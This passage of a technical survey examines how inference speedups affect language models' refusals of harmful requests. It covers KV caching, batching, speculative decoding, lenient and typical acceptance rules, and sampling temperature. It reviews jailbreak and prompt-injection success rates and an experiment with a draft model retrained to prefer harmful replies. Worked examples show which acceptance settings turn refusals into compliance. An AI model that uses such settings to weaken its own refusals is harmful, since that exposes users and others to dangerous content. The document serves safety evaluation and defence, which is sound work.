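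Recomputing the cache partway through a chain of reasoning can also change the text that follows. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) stopped a 14-billion-parameter model partway through its answer to each of 200 graduate-level science questions. The model then continued once from the cache it had built while writing and once from a cache recomputed from the same tokens in a single pass. Each continuation was identical when rerun, but the two differed from each other on 166 questions and were graded differently on 20. Accuracy differed by only one point. In FP32, the continuations all matched. When Lorup swapped the caches on 67 of the questions where the continuations differed, the continuations swapped too every time.

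Chodavarapu and Xu found that generation with the KV cache had higher accuracy than generation without it in 8 of 9 conditions, and they infer that rounding pushes answers in a consistent direction. Neither Patodiya nor Lorup found such a bias, and Rane's result for prefix caching was almost exactly zero. Chodavarapu and Xu's nine conditions also used only three models and one benchmark, so they are not independent. Their two test programs probably also differed in some unintended way, so the bias is weak evidence against exact caching.

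### Beyond one small model

Rane tested one 4-billion-parameter model on one version of vLLM and one GPU, and did not test models trained to reason at length, which may vary more. Pape and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model in vLLM twelve times with greedy decoding, and its score on 198 science questions varied by about ±2.6 points. The non-reasoning version's score varied by ±1.4 points.

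Larger models show the same broad pattern. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested models with 9 and 27 billion parameters that pick an answer from a fixed list, for example to classify what a customer wants. Restarts and switching the engine, batch size or kernel changed at most 0.92% of decisions, while FP8 weights changed 2.12% for the smaller model and 1.62% for the larger. Neither model writes out its reasoning, which may be why both the noise and the FP8 effect were smaller than in Rane's experiment.

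Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, used a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model in vLLM to judge whether device documents met regulatory requirements. With eight requests at a time and ordinary kernels, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5. With batch-invariant kernels, all 350 outputs were identical. This supports Rane's explanation for batching, but Suzuki did not test speculative decoding. One newer Qwen model could not run in the batch-invariant mode, and vLLM still labels the mode as beta. In the failed EAGLE test described earlier, the mode missed two operations on one type of GPU, which is another reason to repeat Rane's test on the hardware in use.

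The questions were also harmless, and Rane graded answers, not refusals. Exact features should also leave tokens unchanged on harmful prompts under batch-invariant kernels, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers doesn't depend on what the text is about. The flip rate of roughly 1.6% with ordinary kernels can't be assumed to hold for refusals, because it depends on token margins and answer length, and a model may decide whether to refuse within its first few tokens, by a margin that none of these experiments measured.

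## Refusals under speculative decoding and batching

Sahil Kadadekar, an independent researcher, tested safety behaviour directly in two sets of experiments, one on speculative decoding and one on batching. Both used greedy decoding and mostly small open models. In the main experiment of each set, the speedup changed fewer than 1% of safety scores. Most of the score changes under batching that Kadadekar then checked by hand were scoring errors. A later study by another team found a larger loss of jailbreak resistance under speculative decoding, which rounding alone does not easily explain.

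### The same prompts with and without a draft

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) ran 953 prompts through three target models in vLLM, first with each model alone and then with a smaller draft model from the same family. The pairs were Llama-3.2-3B with a 1B draft, Qwen2.5-3B with a 1.5B draft, and Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 0.5B draft.

The safety part of the test had 468 prompts: 100 harmful requests from AdvBench (a standard collection), 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 questions about social bias and 50 about common misconceptions. The other 485 prompts were multiple-choice knowledge and science questions, included as a control. A program scored the replies by searching for patterns such as refusal phrases.

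Under the strict acceptance rule, 2,592 of the 2,859 replies (90.66%) matched the target model's own reply byte for byte. Of the 267 that differed, 10 received a different safety score and one received a different score on a knowledge question. Kadadekar reports the 10 as 0.35% of all comparisons, but about half of those were knowledge questions. The 10 make up 0.71% of the 1,404 safety comparisons. For every pair of models, the refusal rate on AdvBench was the same with and without the draft model (79%, 97% and 98%).

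Kadadekar attributes the 267 differences to rounding. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) supports this with an experiment on school mathematics problems, processed one at a time. Speculative decoding changed the greedy text on 61 of 100 problems, a larger share than in Kadadekar's test, probably because worked solutions are longer than refusals or multiple-choice answers. When every pass of the model processed the same number of positions, the text was identical with and without a draft on all 100 problems. This text differed from ordinary one-token-at-a-time generation on 66 problems, so changing the number of positions per pass can change the text even without a draft.

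Kadadekar also tested *typical acceptance*, a relaxed rule that accepts draft tokens to which the target model gives a reasonably high probability. It changed the scores of only 2 to 4 of the 953 prompts per pair. This is weak evidence about relaxed rules, because at temperature zero the target gives all its probability to one token, leaving almost no others for a relaxed rule to accept. The server may not have used a relaxed rule, since Kadadekar selected it with a vLLM option named "probabilistic", which could equally describe the exact rule.

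### A draft trained to prefer harmful answers

Kadadekar then tried to make the draft model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, as dangerous as possible. Kadadekar retrained it on 12,800 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset that records which reply people preferred, with the labels swapped so that training favoured the replies people had rejected. On its own, the retrained draft refused 2% of harmful requests, down from 93%. When it drafted for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, all 4,006 replies were byte-for-byte identical to those produced with the ordinary draft.

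The acceptance proof predicts this, because at temperature zero the server can output only the target's top choice. A harmful draft therefore changes how many tokens each pass adds, but not which ones. Likewise, the ordinary draft refused more often than its target (93% against 79%), but the speculative server still refused 79% of the time.

Rounding changed 9% of replies relative to the target model alone, but none when Kadadekar swapped the draft models. The *Vega-Fafnir* result suggests why. Both speculative servers checked the same number of tokens per pass, so they probably added numbers in the same order.

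The identical text is good evidence against two of the software faults described earlier. If the server sometimes let draft tokens through unchecked, or left rejected tokens in the cache, two such different drafts would almost certainly have produced different replies. A fault that does not depend on the draft would affect both runs equally, so only the comparison with the target model running alone can reveal it.

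These results call for some caution because the 4,006 replies came from only 953 prompts. Kadadekar ran all of them under each acceptance rule, and 420 of them again at five draft lengths. The paper also doesn't report an acceptance rate for the harmful draft. A much lower rate on harmful requests would have confirmed that the server was using that draft.

Speculative decoding can leak private information even when it leaves the output unchanged. Kadadekar cites an attack by Wei and colleagues in which an observer identifies users' prompts from the timing of the decoding.

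### Where the equivalence claim goes too far

The paper also claims that speculative decoding is statistically equivalent to ordinary decoding within a margin of 3 percentage points. It uses a standard equivalence test, which passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. In the main experiment, 25 of 27 comparisons passed.

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's *minimum detectable effect* of 7.4 to 8.3 points per model pair, which is the smallest true change that the experiment would usually detect. By the usual convention (an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level), this effect is 2.8 times the standard error, so the standard error would be at least 2.6 points. The 90% interval would then extend at least 4.3 points on either side of the estimate, and even an observed difference of zero would fail a 3-point equivalence test. The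 equivalence test may have used a smaller standard error, for example by pairing the two replies to each prompt, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

One of the passes cannot be right. In an additional experiment, Qwen2.5-3B's score on the jailbreak prompts rose 2.7 points, from 40.8% to 43.5%, and the paper lists this as equivalent. The confidence interval ends below 3 points only if 1.645 standard errors are less than the remaining 0.3 points, which requires a standard error below 0.18 points. Even in the least noisy case, where every flip goes in the same direction, this would take about 7,900 prompts, and Kadadekar had 120.

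That comparison also says little about speculative decoding, because it set a speculative server running in BF16 against results in FP16. The change of format left only 36% to 53% of texts identical. (The abstract gives these figures as the share that changed.)

According to the paper, both servers in the two comparisons that failed the test answered every question on the knowledge or science set correctly, so the standard error formula gave zero and the test was invalid. Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer normally get many of these questions wrong, so a perfect score suggests a problem with the grading or the analysis.

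Repeated runs make the evidence look larger than it is. The published confidence intervals for AdvBench correspond to 200 independent replies, but there were only 100 prompts. Kadadekar also repeated the experiment with two random seeds and pooled 36,054 replies, which lowers the stated minimum detectable effect to 4.3 points. The seed has no effect at temperature zero, and the two seeds gave identical text, so the second copy adds no information about other prompts.

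The flip count is better evidence. Ten flips in 1,404 safety comparisons put the true flip rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence, if the comparisons are independent. A score cannot change by more than the share of prompts that flip, so the net change is well within the 3-point margin. Even if all ten flips came from the 660 comparisons that used harmful requests or jailbreaks, the limit would be 2.6%, still inside the margin. Kadadekar's conclusion therefore holds for the three pairs combined, although the published tests don't establish it. The evidence for any single model is much weaker. Refusal rates can match at 79% because flips in opposite directions cancel out, and even zero flips in 100 prompts would only just exclude a flip rate of 3%.

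In a further run, Llama-3.1-70B with an 8-billion-parameter draft model refused 83.9% of harmful requests. Kadadekar never ran the 70B model without the draft model, so this result can't show whether speculation changed the refusal rate, and Kadadekar correctly says that it is not an equivalence test. The published interval of 81% to 86% is also too narrow, because the 700 replies came from the same 100 prompts run seven times. With 100 independent prompts, the interval would be about 76% to 90%.

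Banterhearts' *TR144* (2026), the protocol that Kadadekar's lab published before the experiment, called for the speculative safety flips to be checked first and for at least 300 human judgements. The paper reports labels from a judge model for the main experiment, but no human review of the ten flips. The missing review matters because human review greatly reduced the number of flips in the batching experiments.

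### Refusal flips from batching

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) first tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Changing the batch conditions flipped 0.51% of safety scores and 0.14% of scores on knowledge, science and truthfulness questions. At face value, these rates suggest that batching changed safety scores more than three times as often as the other scores.

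Kadadekar then read 63 replies that the scoring program had flagged as changed and found that only 17 were genuine changes of behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words, and the program had recognised only one of the refusals. Kadadekar therefore lowered the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%, almost the same as the 0.14% on the control questions, which means that most of the apparent safety effect came from scoring errors.

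The corrected rate is a rough estimate. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), a longer account of the same experiments, derives it from an initial rate of 0.6%. Starting from 0.51% would give 0.14%. The true rate could also be higher, because one reviewer made all the judgements and looked only at replies whose score had changed. If a reply opened with a refusal phrase and then gave harmful help, as in one of Vitale's examples, the program could count it as a refusal both before and after, and the reviewer would never see it.

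A larger experiment covered 15 models and 127,224 scored replies. Safety scores flipped 0.94 times as often as control scores, so the original gap did not generalize. The safety flip rate ranged from zero for TinyLlama to 2.39% for Microsoft's phi-2. A model's safety training method did not predict its flip rate, though 15 models are too few to rule out a connection.

The share of replies whose wording changed predicted the flip rate much better, with a correlation of 0.91. The Banterhearts report suggests using this share as an easily measured warning sign, with more than 1% of safety scores expected to flip if batching changes more than 15% of replies. The correlation may partly reflect the scoring, which relied on pattern matching alone in this experiment. When a model rewords more refusals, there are more chances for one to be misclassified.

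To test the cause, Kadadekar used a data-centre GPU to rerun 55 prompts whose scores had flipped in the first experiment. With ordinary kernels, 22 scores flipped again, but with batch-invariant kernels no score flipped and no text changed. All 22 flips were on safety prompts, so this extends Rane's result beyond graded answers. Kadadekar chose these prompts because they were unstable, so the rate of 22 in 55 does not describe typical traffic.

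The other 33 prompts did not flip on the new GPU, and 7 of the 22 that did flip went in the opposite direction from before. One would expect this if the model was close to the boundary between refusing and complying on these prompts, so that small differences in hardware or software determined the outcome.

### Which way refusals flip

An operator would worry more about flips if they usually turned refusals into harmful answers. Kadadekar's batching experiments disagree about this.

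| Experiment | Flips towards unsafe | Flips towards safe |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models, after correcting the scorer's handling of special characters | 26 | 18 |
| Fifteen models | 81 | 159 |
| Batches with different mixes of requests | 28 | 3 |

A split of 26 to 18 could easily arise by chance. The other two splits look too uneven to be chance, but they go in opposite directions. Kadadekar concludes that the direction depends on the set of models. Repeated counting is another likely reason they differ. Each prompt ran at several batch sizes, so a model that was close to flipping on one prompt could contribute several flips in the same direction.

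The third experiment tested whether the content of other users' requests affects refusals. Kadadekar put test prompts into batches of eight with five different mixes of requests and found no overall effect on safety scores, but the test could have missed any change smaller than 4.7 points. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

The 31 flips came from three of the mixes, with 9 to 12 in each. If mostly the same prompts flipped in each mix, only about a dozen of the flips were independent. A split of 11 to 1, the strongest that Kadadekar found, has a probability of about 0.6% if both directions are equally likely. This is unusual enough to justify a larger test, but it does not suggest that a neighbour's content matters, because the split was similar across the mixes.

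### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a speedup flips each safety score with probability r. The chance of seeing no flips in n independent prompts is (1 − r)^n. A tester can exclude a flip rate with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If one prompt flips, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs more prompts to rule out the same rate.

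| Flip rate to exclude | Prompts needed if none flips | Prompts needed if one flips |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 160 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.16% (Kadadekar's corrected batching rate) | 1,900 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A test on the 100 AdvBench prompts can therefore rule out a large change in refusals, but it would usually miss flips at the rate Kadadekar found for batching. Rane's 3,380 unchanged texts give an upper limit of 0.09% on the rate of changes, but only for harmless questions. These limits apply to prompts like the ones tested, and the prompts must all be different because a deterministic server gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated.

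The calculation covers flips in either direction, so a flip rate of 1% could change the overall refusal rate by anywhere from zero to one percentage point.

Testing with random sampling requires many more replies, because speculative and ordinary replies to the same prompt no longer match and the tester has to compare overall refusal rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 95% to 94%, a tester would need roughly 8,000 replies from each server.

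Testers can learn more from each prompt by comparing the model's scores as well as its final answers. *SpecPilot* (2026) describes *token forcing*, a method that checks every token statistically against the standard server. In its measurements of ordinary speculative decoding, where the outputs first differed, one of the two competing tokens was at most about 26% more likely than the other. Replacing "Sorry" with "Sure" in the earlier refusal example would be far outside this range, and a single such case would justify looking for a bug.

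### A newer test with a different result

Kadadekar surveyed published work on speculative decoding and found no other comparison of safety scores with and without the exact method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since published one in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, as a baseline for their study of relaxed rules. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who found faults in batching software.) The comparison used greedy decoding, batches of 32 and five draft tokens per round, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded.

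The safety test consisted of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 *prompt injections*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that a model is working on. The paper reports the proportion of the gap between the draft and target models that the speculative server preserved. The table converts this back into the share of attacks that failed.

| Attack and target model | Target alone | Exact speculative decoding | Draft alone |
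|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 90.8% | 19.5% |
| Jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 84.1% | 10.5% |
| Prompt injection, Qwen3-8B | 82.0% | 75.3% | 3.0% |
| Prompt injection, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 81.7% | 6.0% |

On Llama, speculative decoding raised the share of successful jailbreaks from 8.5% to about 16%. This is a net increase of about 15 prompts in 200, so the outcome must have flipped on at least about 7.5% of prompts. That rate is about ten times the flip rate in Kadadekar's speculative decoding test and three times the highest rate among the 15 models in the batching experiment.

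Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not explain the drop. Jailbreaks may bring a model closer to an even chance of refusing than plain harmful requests do, so that rounding changes the outcome more often, but it would still be surprising for the changes to go so heavily in one direction. The judge model may also have scored similar replies differently. A software bug is also possible, especially with 32 requests in a batch, because research code has mishandled positions and cache entries in batches before. Counting how many speculative replies matched the target model's text would have helped to separate these explanations.

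The proof assumes correct software, so the result does not refute it. But the result means Kadadekar's finding may not apply to other implementations or harder attacks. An operator who sees a drop of this size should repeat the test with batch-invariant kernels. If the drop remains, the cause is probably a bug or the scoring.

The speeds in this study fit the theory well. With Qwen, exact speculation made mathematics answers 1.81 times as fast but jailbreak replies only 1.05 times as fast. The draft model resisted few of the jailbreaks on its own, so the target model presumably had to reject many of the draft's tokens when it refused.

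### What remains untested

The most important gap is sampling above temperature zero, because many services sample their replies, and a faulty acceptance rule can skew those replies towards the draft model's even if greedy tests pass. The Banterhearts protocol included an optional set of 9,870 replies at higher temperatures, but Kadadekar's paper has no such results and makes no claim about sampling. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested temperatures up to 1.0, but only with relaxed acceptance rules and their proposed repair for those rules. Chordiya found no difference in word frequencies at temperature 1, but that comparison did not test refusals.

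Temperature can also change refusals by itself, so a fair test has to run the target model alone at the same temperature. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes removing this effect by having the server first check whether the greedy reply begins as a refusal. If it does, the server returns that reply; otherwise, it samples as usual. On such a server, the temperature-zero tests would apply directly to the decision to refuse, even for users who choose a high temperature.

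Kadadekar did not test EAGLE or Medusa, two methods that can arrange draft tokens in a tree. Rane's run with EAGLE-3 reproduced the target model's text exactly under batch-invariant kernels, but it drafted only three tokens per round and used harmless questions. According to *SpecPilot*, checking a tree can change a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, if the target model runs at full precision. A server bug could still let a token attend to the wrong branch, and none of these safety tests would have detected it.

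Kadadekar's 70-billion-parameter run had no control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also used targets with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but at those sizes they report results only for relaxed rules. Operators usually split models this large across several GPUs, which adds another source of rounding differences. Tests on a single laptop GPU may therefore underestimate how often replies change.

Kadadekar tested only single requests, not long conversations or agents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues included AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents that use tools, but again published no results for the exact method. In Patodiya's agent experiments, prefix caching alone changed the course of at least a third of the tasks. Rounding could therefore change an agent's actions well before the agent reaches a request it should refuse, and a test that starts with that request would miss the effect.

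## Acceptance and sampling rules that change the distribution

Under the strict acceptance rule, an unsafe draft model reduces speed but doesn't change what users read. Some servers relax the rule so that more draft tokens pass, which lets the draft model's behaviour affect the output. Some relaxed rules cap how much more likely a token can become, some exclude tokens that have low probability under the target model, and some do neither. Temperature and truncation settings also change how often a model refuses, whatever acceptance rule the server uses.

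### Lenience

Leviathan and colleagues describe a simple relaxation in an appendix to their original paper. The server multiplies the draft probability by a number l between 0 and 1, the *lenience*, before the test. It therefore accepts token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / (l · q(x))),

where p is again the target's distribution and q the draft's. After a rejection, the server can draw the replacement from the positive part of p(x) − l · q(x), rescaled to add up to 1. Setting l = 1 gives the strict rule, and smaller values accept more tokens.

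In the refusal example, the target gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here" probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the draft gives them 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. With l = 0.5, the server accepts "Sorry" every time the draft proposes it, "Sure" with probability 0.07/0.25 = 0.28, and "Here" with probability 0.03/0.15 = 0.20. The accepted proposals add 0.20, 0.14 and 0.06 to the tokens' output probabilities, and the server rejects the other 60% of proposals. The difference p − 0.5q is positive only for "Sorry", so every replacement is "Sorry". Its output probability is therefore 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 instead of 0.90, while the probability of "Sure" doubles to 0.14.

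The table repeats the calculation for other values. The last column gives Leviathan and colleagues' speedups for translating English into German, with an 11-billion-parameter target and a 77-million-parameter draft.

| Lenience | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" | Speedup in translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict) | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 3.1× |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 3.6× |
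| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | no figure |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 5× |

Lenience still guarantees that no token becomes more than 1/l times as likely as it was under the target. At l = 0.5, "Sure" and "Here" are both at that ceiling, so even a draft that never refuses could not lower the probability of "Sorry" below 0.80. At l = 0.1, the ceiling is so high that the server accepts every draft token, and the draft model alone determines the chance of a refusal. The factors multiply across tokens, so the guarantee weakens quickly as a reply gets longer.

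A safer draft raises the refusal rate instead. If the draft proposed "Sorry" 95% of the time, "Sure" 3% and "Here" 2%, a server with l = 0.5 would accept every proposal and refusals would rise to 95%. The draft's safety training therefore matters under lenience, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that drafts can resist far fewer jailbreaks than their targets.

This form of lenience has no effect at temperature zero, where every token but one has a target probability of 0. Leviathan and colleagues suggest using the probabilities from before the greedy adjustment instead, and accepting a draft token if p(x) is at least l times the top token's probability. (Their paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) "Sure" has 7.8% of the probability of "Sorry", so the server always rejects it at l = 0.1 and accepts it at l = 0.05. If the draft is also greedy, it always proposes "Sure", and lowering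 l from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the refusal rate from 100% to 0%.

### A second parameter

Xian, He and colleagues (2026), in *VIA-SD*, set out a more general family of rules, which they credit to a 2023 article by Tran-Thien. It has two parameters, here called a and b:

- The server accepts token x with probability min(1, p(x) / ((1 − a) · q(x))).
- After a rejection, it draws from the positive part of p(x)/b − q(x), rescaled to add up to 1. The value of b must be at least 1 − a.

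The strict rule has a = 0 and b = 1. Setting b = 1 − a gives the lenient rule above, with l = 1 − a.

If the operator chooses b so that the positive parts add up to exactly the chance of rejection, the rescaling is unnecessary and each token's probability also has a lower limit. Each token keeps its draft probability if that lies between p(x)/b and p(x)/(1 − a), and otherwise the server moves it to the nearer limit. In the refusal example with a = 0.5, this b is 1.125. "Sorry" rises from the draft's 0.20 to its lower limit of 0.90/1.125 = 0.80, while "Sure" and "Here" fall to their upper limits of 0.14 and 0.06.

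This is the same result as with simple lenience, because "Sorry" is the only replacement token in both cases. With several possible refusal openings, the lower limit would stop any one of them from disappearing. But the right b depends on p and q, so the server has to recalculate it at each position, and the protection varies along the reply. A b above the right value can break the upper limit by giving most of the rejected probability to a single unlikely token.

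Xian and colleagues also give a formula for the rejection rate, but it is correct only for a = 0. In the refusal example with a = 0.5, the formula gives 80%, but the server rejects 60% of draft tokens.

### Typical acceptance

Medusa, which adds several small drafting heads to the target model, introduced a rule that ignores the draft's probabilities. *Typical acceptance* keeps a draft token if the target gives it a high enough probability:

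p(x) > min(ε, δ · exp(−H)), with H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

The operator chooses ε and δ. H is the entropy of the target's distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. The threshold is lower when H is high, and it never exceeds ε.

In the refusal example, H is about 0.39, so exp(−H) is 0.68. With ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.09 and the server rejects both "Sure" and "Here". With ε = 0.05, it accepts "Sure" whenever the draft proposes it, which is half the time, so "Sure" would appear in at least 50% of replies instead of 7%.

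The rule still limits how unlikely an accepted token can be. At a position like this one, it rejects a token with a target probability of one in a million, however often the draft proposes it. For tokens above the threshold, only the threshold limits how much their probability can increase. If it is 0.05, an accepted token can become up to 20 times as likely as before.

Medusa gives the opening of a reply some extra protection by taking the first token of each round greedily from the target model and applying typical acceptance only to the tokens after it. In the refusal example, the reply would therefore begin with "Sorry", and the risk would be in the tokens that follow. Kadadekar's test of typical acceptance provides little evidence about that risk, because it used temperature zero, where the rule relaxes almost nothing.

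### Rules that learn which errors matter

Lenience and typical acceptance both rely on probabilities, which are a poor guide to how much a wrong token matters. Kaplan replaced single tokens in answers from Qwen2.5-7B with plausible alternatives. The model had assigned similar average probabilities to its original digits (0.999) and punctuation (0.989), but replacing a digit changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for punctuation (354 replacements in all).

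Agreement between models is also a weak guide to quality loss. In a separate test of a 3-bit version of the same model, Kaplan found a correlation of only 0.19 between the loss in quality and how closely the model's next-token probabilities matched the original's over each reply. Neither test included refusals, but switching between "Sorry" and "Sure" is probably more like changing a digit than a comma, since that one token can decide the rest of the reply.

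Learned acceptance rules try to deal with this problem directly. Judge Decoding, which Bachmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a small classifier to recognise draft tokens that are acceptable even though the target would have written something else. In simplified form, the server accepts a token if

σ(w · h + c) > t,

where h is the target model's internal vector for the token, w and c are learned numbers, σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, and t is a threshold. Kaplan also describes a rule by Ziashahabi and colleagues that rejects only "pivot" tokens, those that a classifier expects to change the final outcome.

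These rules set no limit on how far a token's probability can move. The developer can measure the classifier's error rate, but that figure applies only to text like that in the test set. A classifier trained on right and wrong answers to harmless questions has seen no examples of the difference between refusing and complying. "Sure" is a good way to begin most replies, so such a classifier might well accept it after a harmful request. A developer could address this by adding harmful requests to the training data and labelling any token that departs from a refusal as an error.

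### Why a quality score does not settle refusals

Kaplan tested a lenience of 0.2 on the same 220 prompts as the strict rule. The average rating on a 7-point scale changed by −0.02 points for Qwen2.5-7B (95% confidence interval −0.14 to +0.10) and −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B (−0.23 to +0.03). Both results were equivalent to ordinary generation within the 0.3-point margin Kaplan had set in advance. Qwen solved 18 of 27 mathematics problems with lenience, compared with 19 and 15 in two ordinary runs.

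The results were less clear for some kinds of prompt. Scores for Qwen's explanations in Chinese fell by 0.31 points (−0.58 to −0.04), but with ten combinations of model and subject, one such result could be due to chance. Llama's scores on hard problems fell by 0.44 points, but they also fell by 0.46 under the strict rule, so the lenient rule was probably not the cause.

The main weakness of this test is that the draft was a 4-bit copy of the target. Its probabilities overlapped with the target's by about 95%, and its own replies scored within 0.10 points of the target's on both models, so a server that accepted every draft token without checking would also have passed. The experiment shows that lenience preserves quality when the draft is nearly as good as the target, but it didn't test a much smaller draft with less safety training. In the refusal example, where the draft and target differ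 greatly, the same lenience of 0.2 cuts refusals from 90% to 50%.

None of the 220 prompts in the quality test tested refusals, so a draft model better suited to that test would not have solved the problem. Relaxed acceptance rules change the output most where the draft and target models disagree. If the draft model has learned to answer questions but not to refuse, the two models will disagree most on harmful requests, which an ordinary quality test leaves out.

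The same gap appears in the evaluation of VIA-SD, a system that Xian and colleagues built on relaxed checking. It skips 45% of the target's layers to make a slimmer checking model, and uses the full target only for tokens on which the slim model's check is inconclusive. With a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the target and a 2-billion-parameter draft, VIA-SD ran 2.32 times as fast as ordinary generation on one set of factual questions, and standard speculative decoding ran 1.55 times as fast. Both answered 32% of the questions correctly.

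The paper has no refusal tests, though it recommends running safety benchmarks before release. It says the method "does not directly change the underlying model's propensity to generate unsafe content". This is true of the target's weights, but users see the system's output, which the paper describes as a mixture of the draft, the slim model and the full target.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature changes the target distribution, so an exact speedup preserves its effect on refusals. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 in the refusal example lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.90 to 0.68 and raises that of "Sure" from 0.07 to 0.19. If the server also applies a lenience of 0.5 and the draft also runs at temperature 2, "Sorry" falls to 0.37. Lenience multiplies the probability of a compliant opening, so it weakens refusals more when temperature has already raised that probability.

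Truncation can offset both effects. At temperature 1, top-p sampling at 0.9 leaves only "Sorry" in the target distribution, and lenience can't restore the other tokens if the server truncates before the acceptance test. At temperature 2, "Sorry" and "Sure" have a combined probability of only 0.875, so the same top-p setting keeps all three tokens and gives no protection. Truncation would remove the refusal altogether if an approximate top-k missed "Sorry", which faults like Anthropic's compiler bug could cause.

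*Refusal-Gated Decoding* measured the effect of temperature on seven open models with 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. It first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three judge models labelled the replies. At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the replies to previously refused prompts were still coherent refusals. The lowest figure was 84.0%, for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 on one of the three prompt sets.

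That measure counts garbled text as a lost refusal, so it overstates how often the models complied. The next table instead shows the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was coherent and not a refusal. The last column gives this share with the safeguard described earlier, which returns greedy refusals unchanged.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 | Temperature 2.0 with safeguard |
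|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |

Even at temperature 1.0, a common setting, a single greedy test would have missed non-refusals on up to 17% of these prompts. Not all of these non-refusals are dangerous, because the models also refused some harmless prompts, and a reply can avoid refusing without giving harmful help. The selection of prompts also exaggerates the net change, because it includes only prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding. Sampling can only lose refusals on these prompts, and any refusals it adds on other prompts aren't counted.

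The first few words of the responses are part of the explanation. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2.0, 43% of samples differed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these used other refusal wording, and the rest didn't match any known refusal opening.

The truncation setting affects readability. With Llama's default top-p of 0.9, 70.5% of replies were garbled at temperature 1.5 and nearly all were at 2.0, so the main experiment used a different truncation method for that model. Because the experiment used only one setting per model, it can't show which setting protects refusals best.

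Average refusal rates can hide much of this instability. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts with inconsistent outcomes rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Yet the overall compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, possibly because some replies were too incoherent to help. Decoding at temperature 0 involves no random sampling, so the 5.1% probably reflects rounding or inconsistent judging.

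In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) separated the effects of temperature and weight quantization. They tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, and used six judge models to score the resulting replies, about 322,000 in total. Reducing the weights to 4 bits lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

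Prasad and Pal found that temperature affected the consistency of a model's decisions more than the average attack success rate. At temperature 1.0, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature together generally did no more harm than their separate effects would suggest. That result applies to compressed weights and doesn't extend to lenience, which can compound with temperature, as in the refusal example. Prasad and Pal recommend reporting how stable a model's decisions are over several samples. Tests of a relaxed acceptance rule need to report this too, at the temperature users will have.

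### Steering with a safer small model

A small model's influence can also make a large model safer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to return to a refusal even after a reply has begun to comply. It drafts tokens for a larger model, and the server chooses each token using a blend of the two models' probabilities:

p(x) + s · (q(x) − p(x)).

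The server counts how often the blend accepts the small model's tokens. When acceptance is high, the server gives the small model a low weight in the blend (s = 0.3 for the Llama 2 models). When acceptance falls, which happens more often on harmful requests, it raises s to 0.8, so the small model contributes 80% of the blend. It then also considers tokens that only the small model ranks highly.

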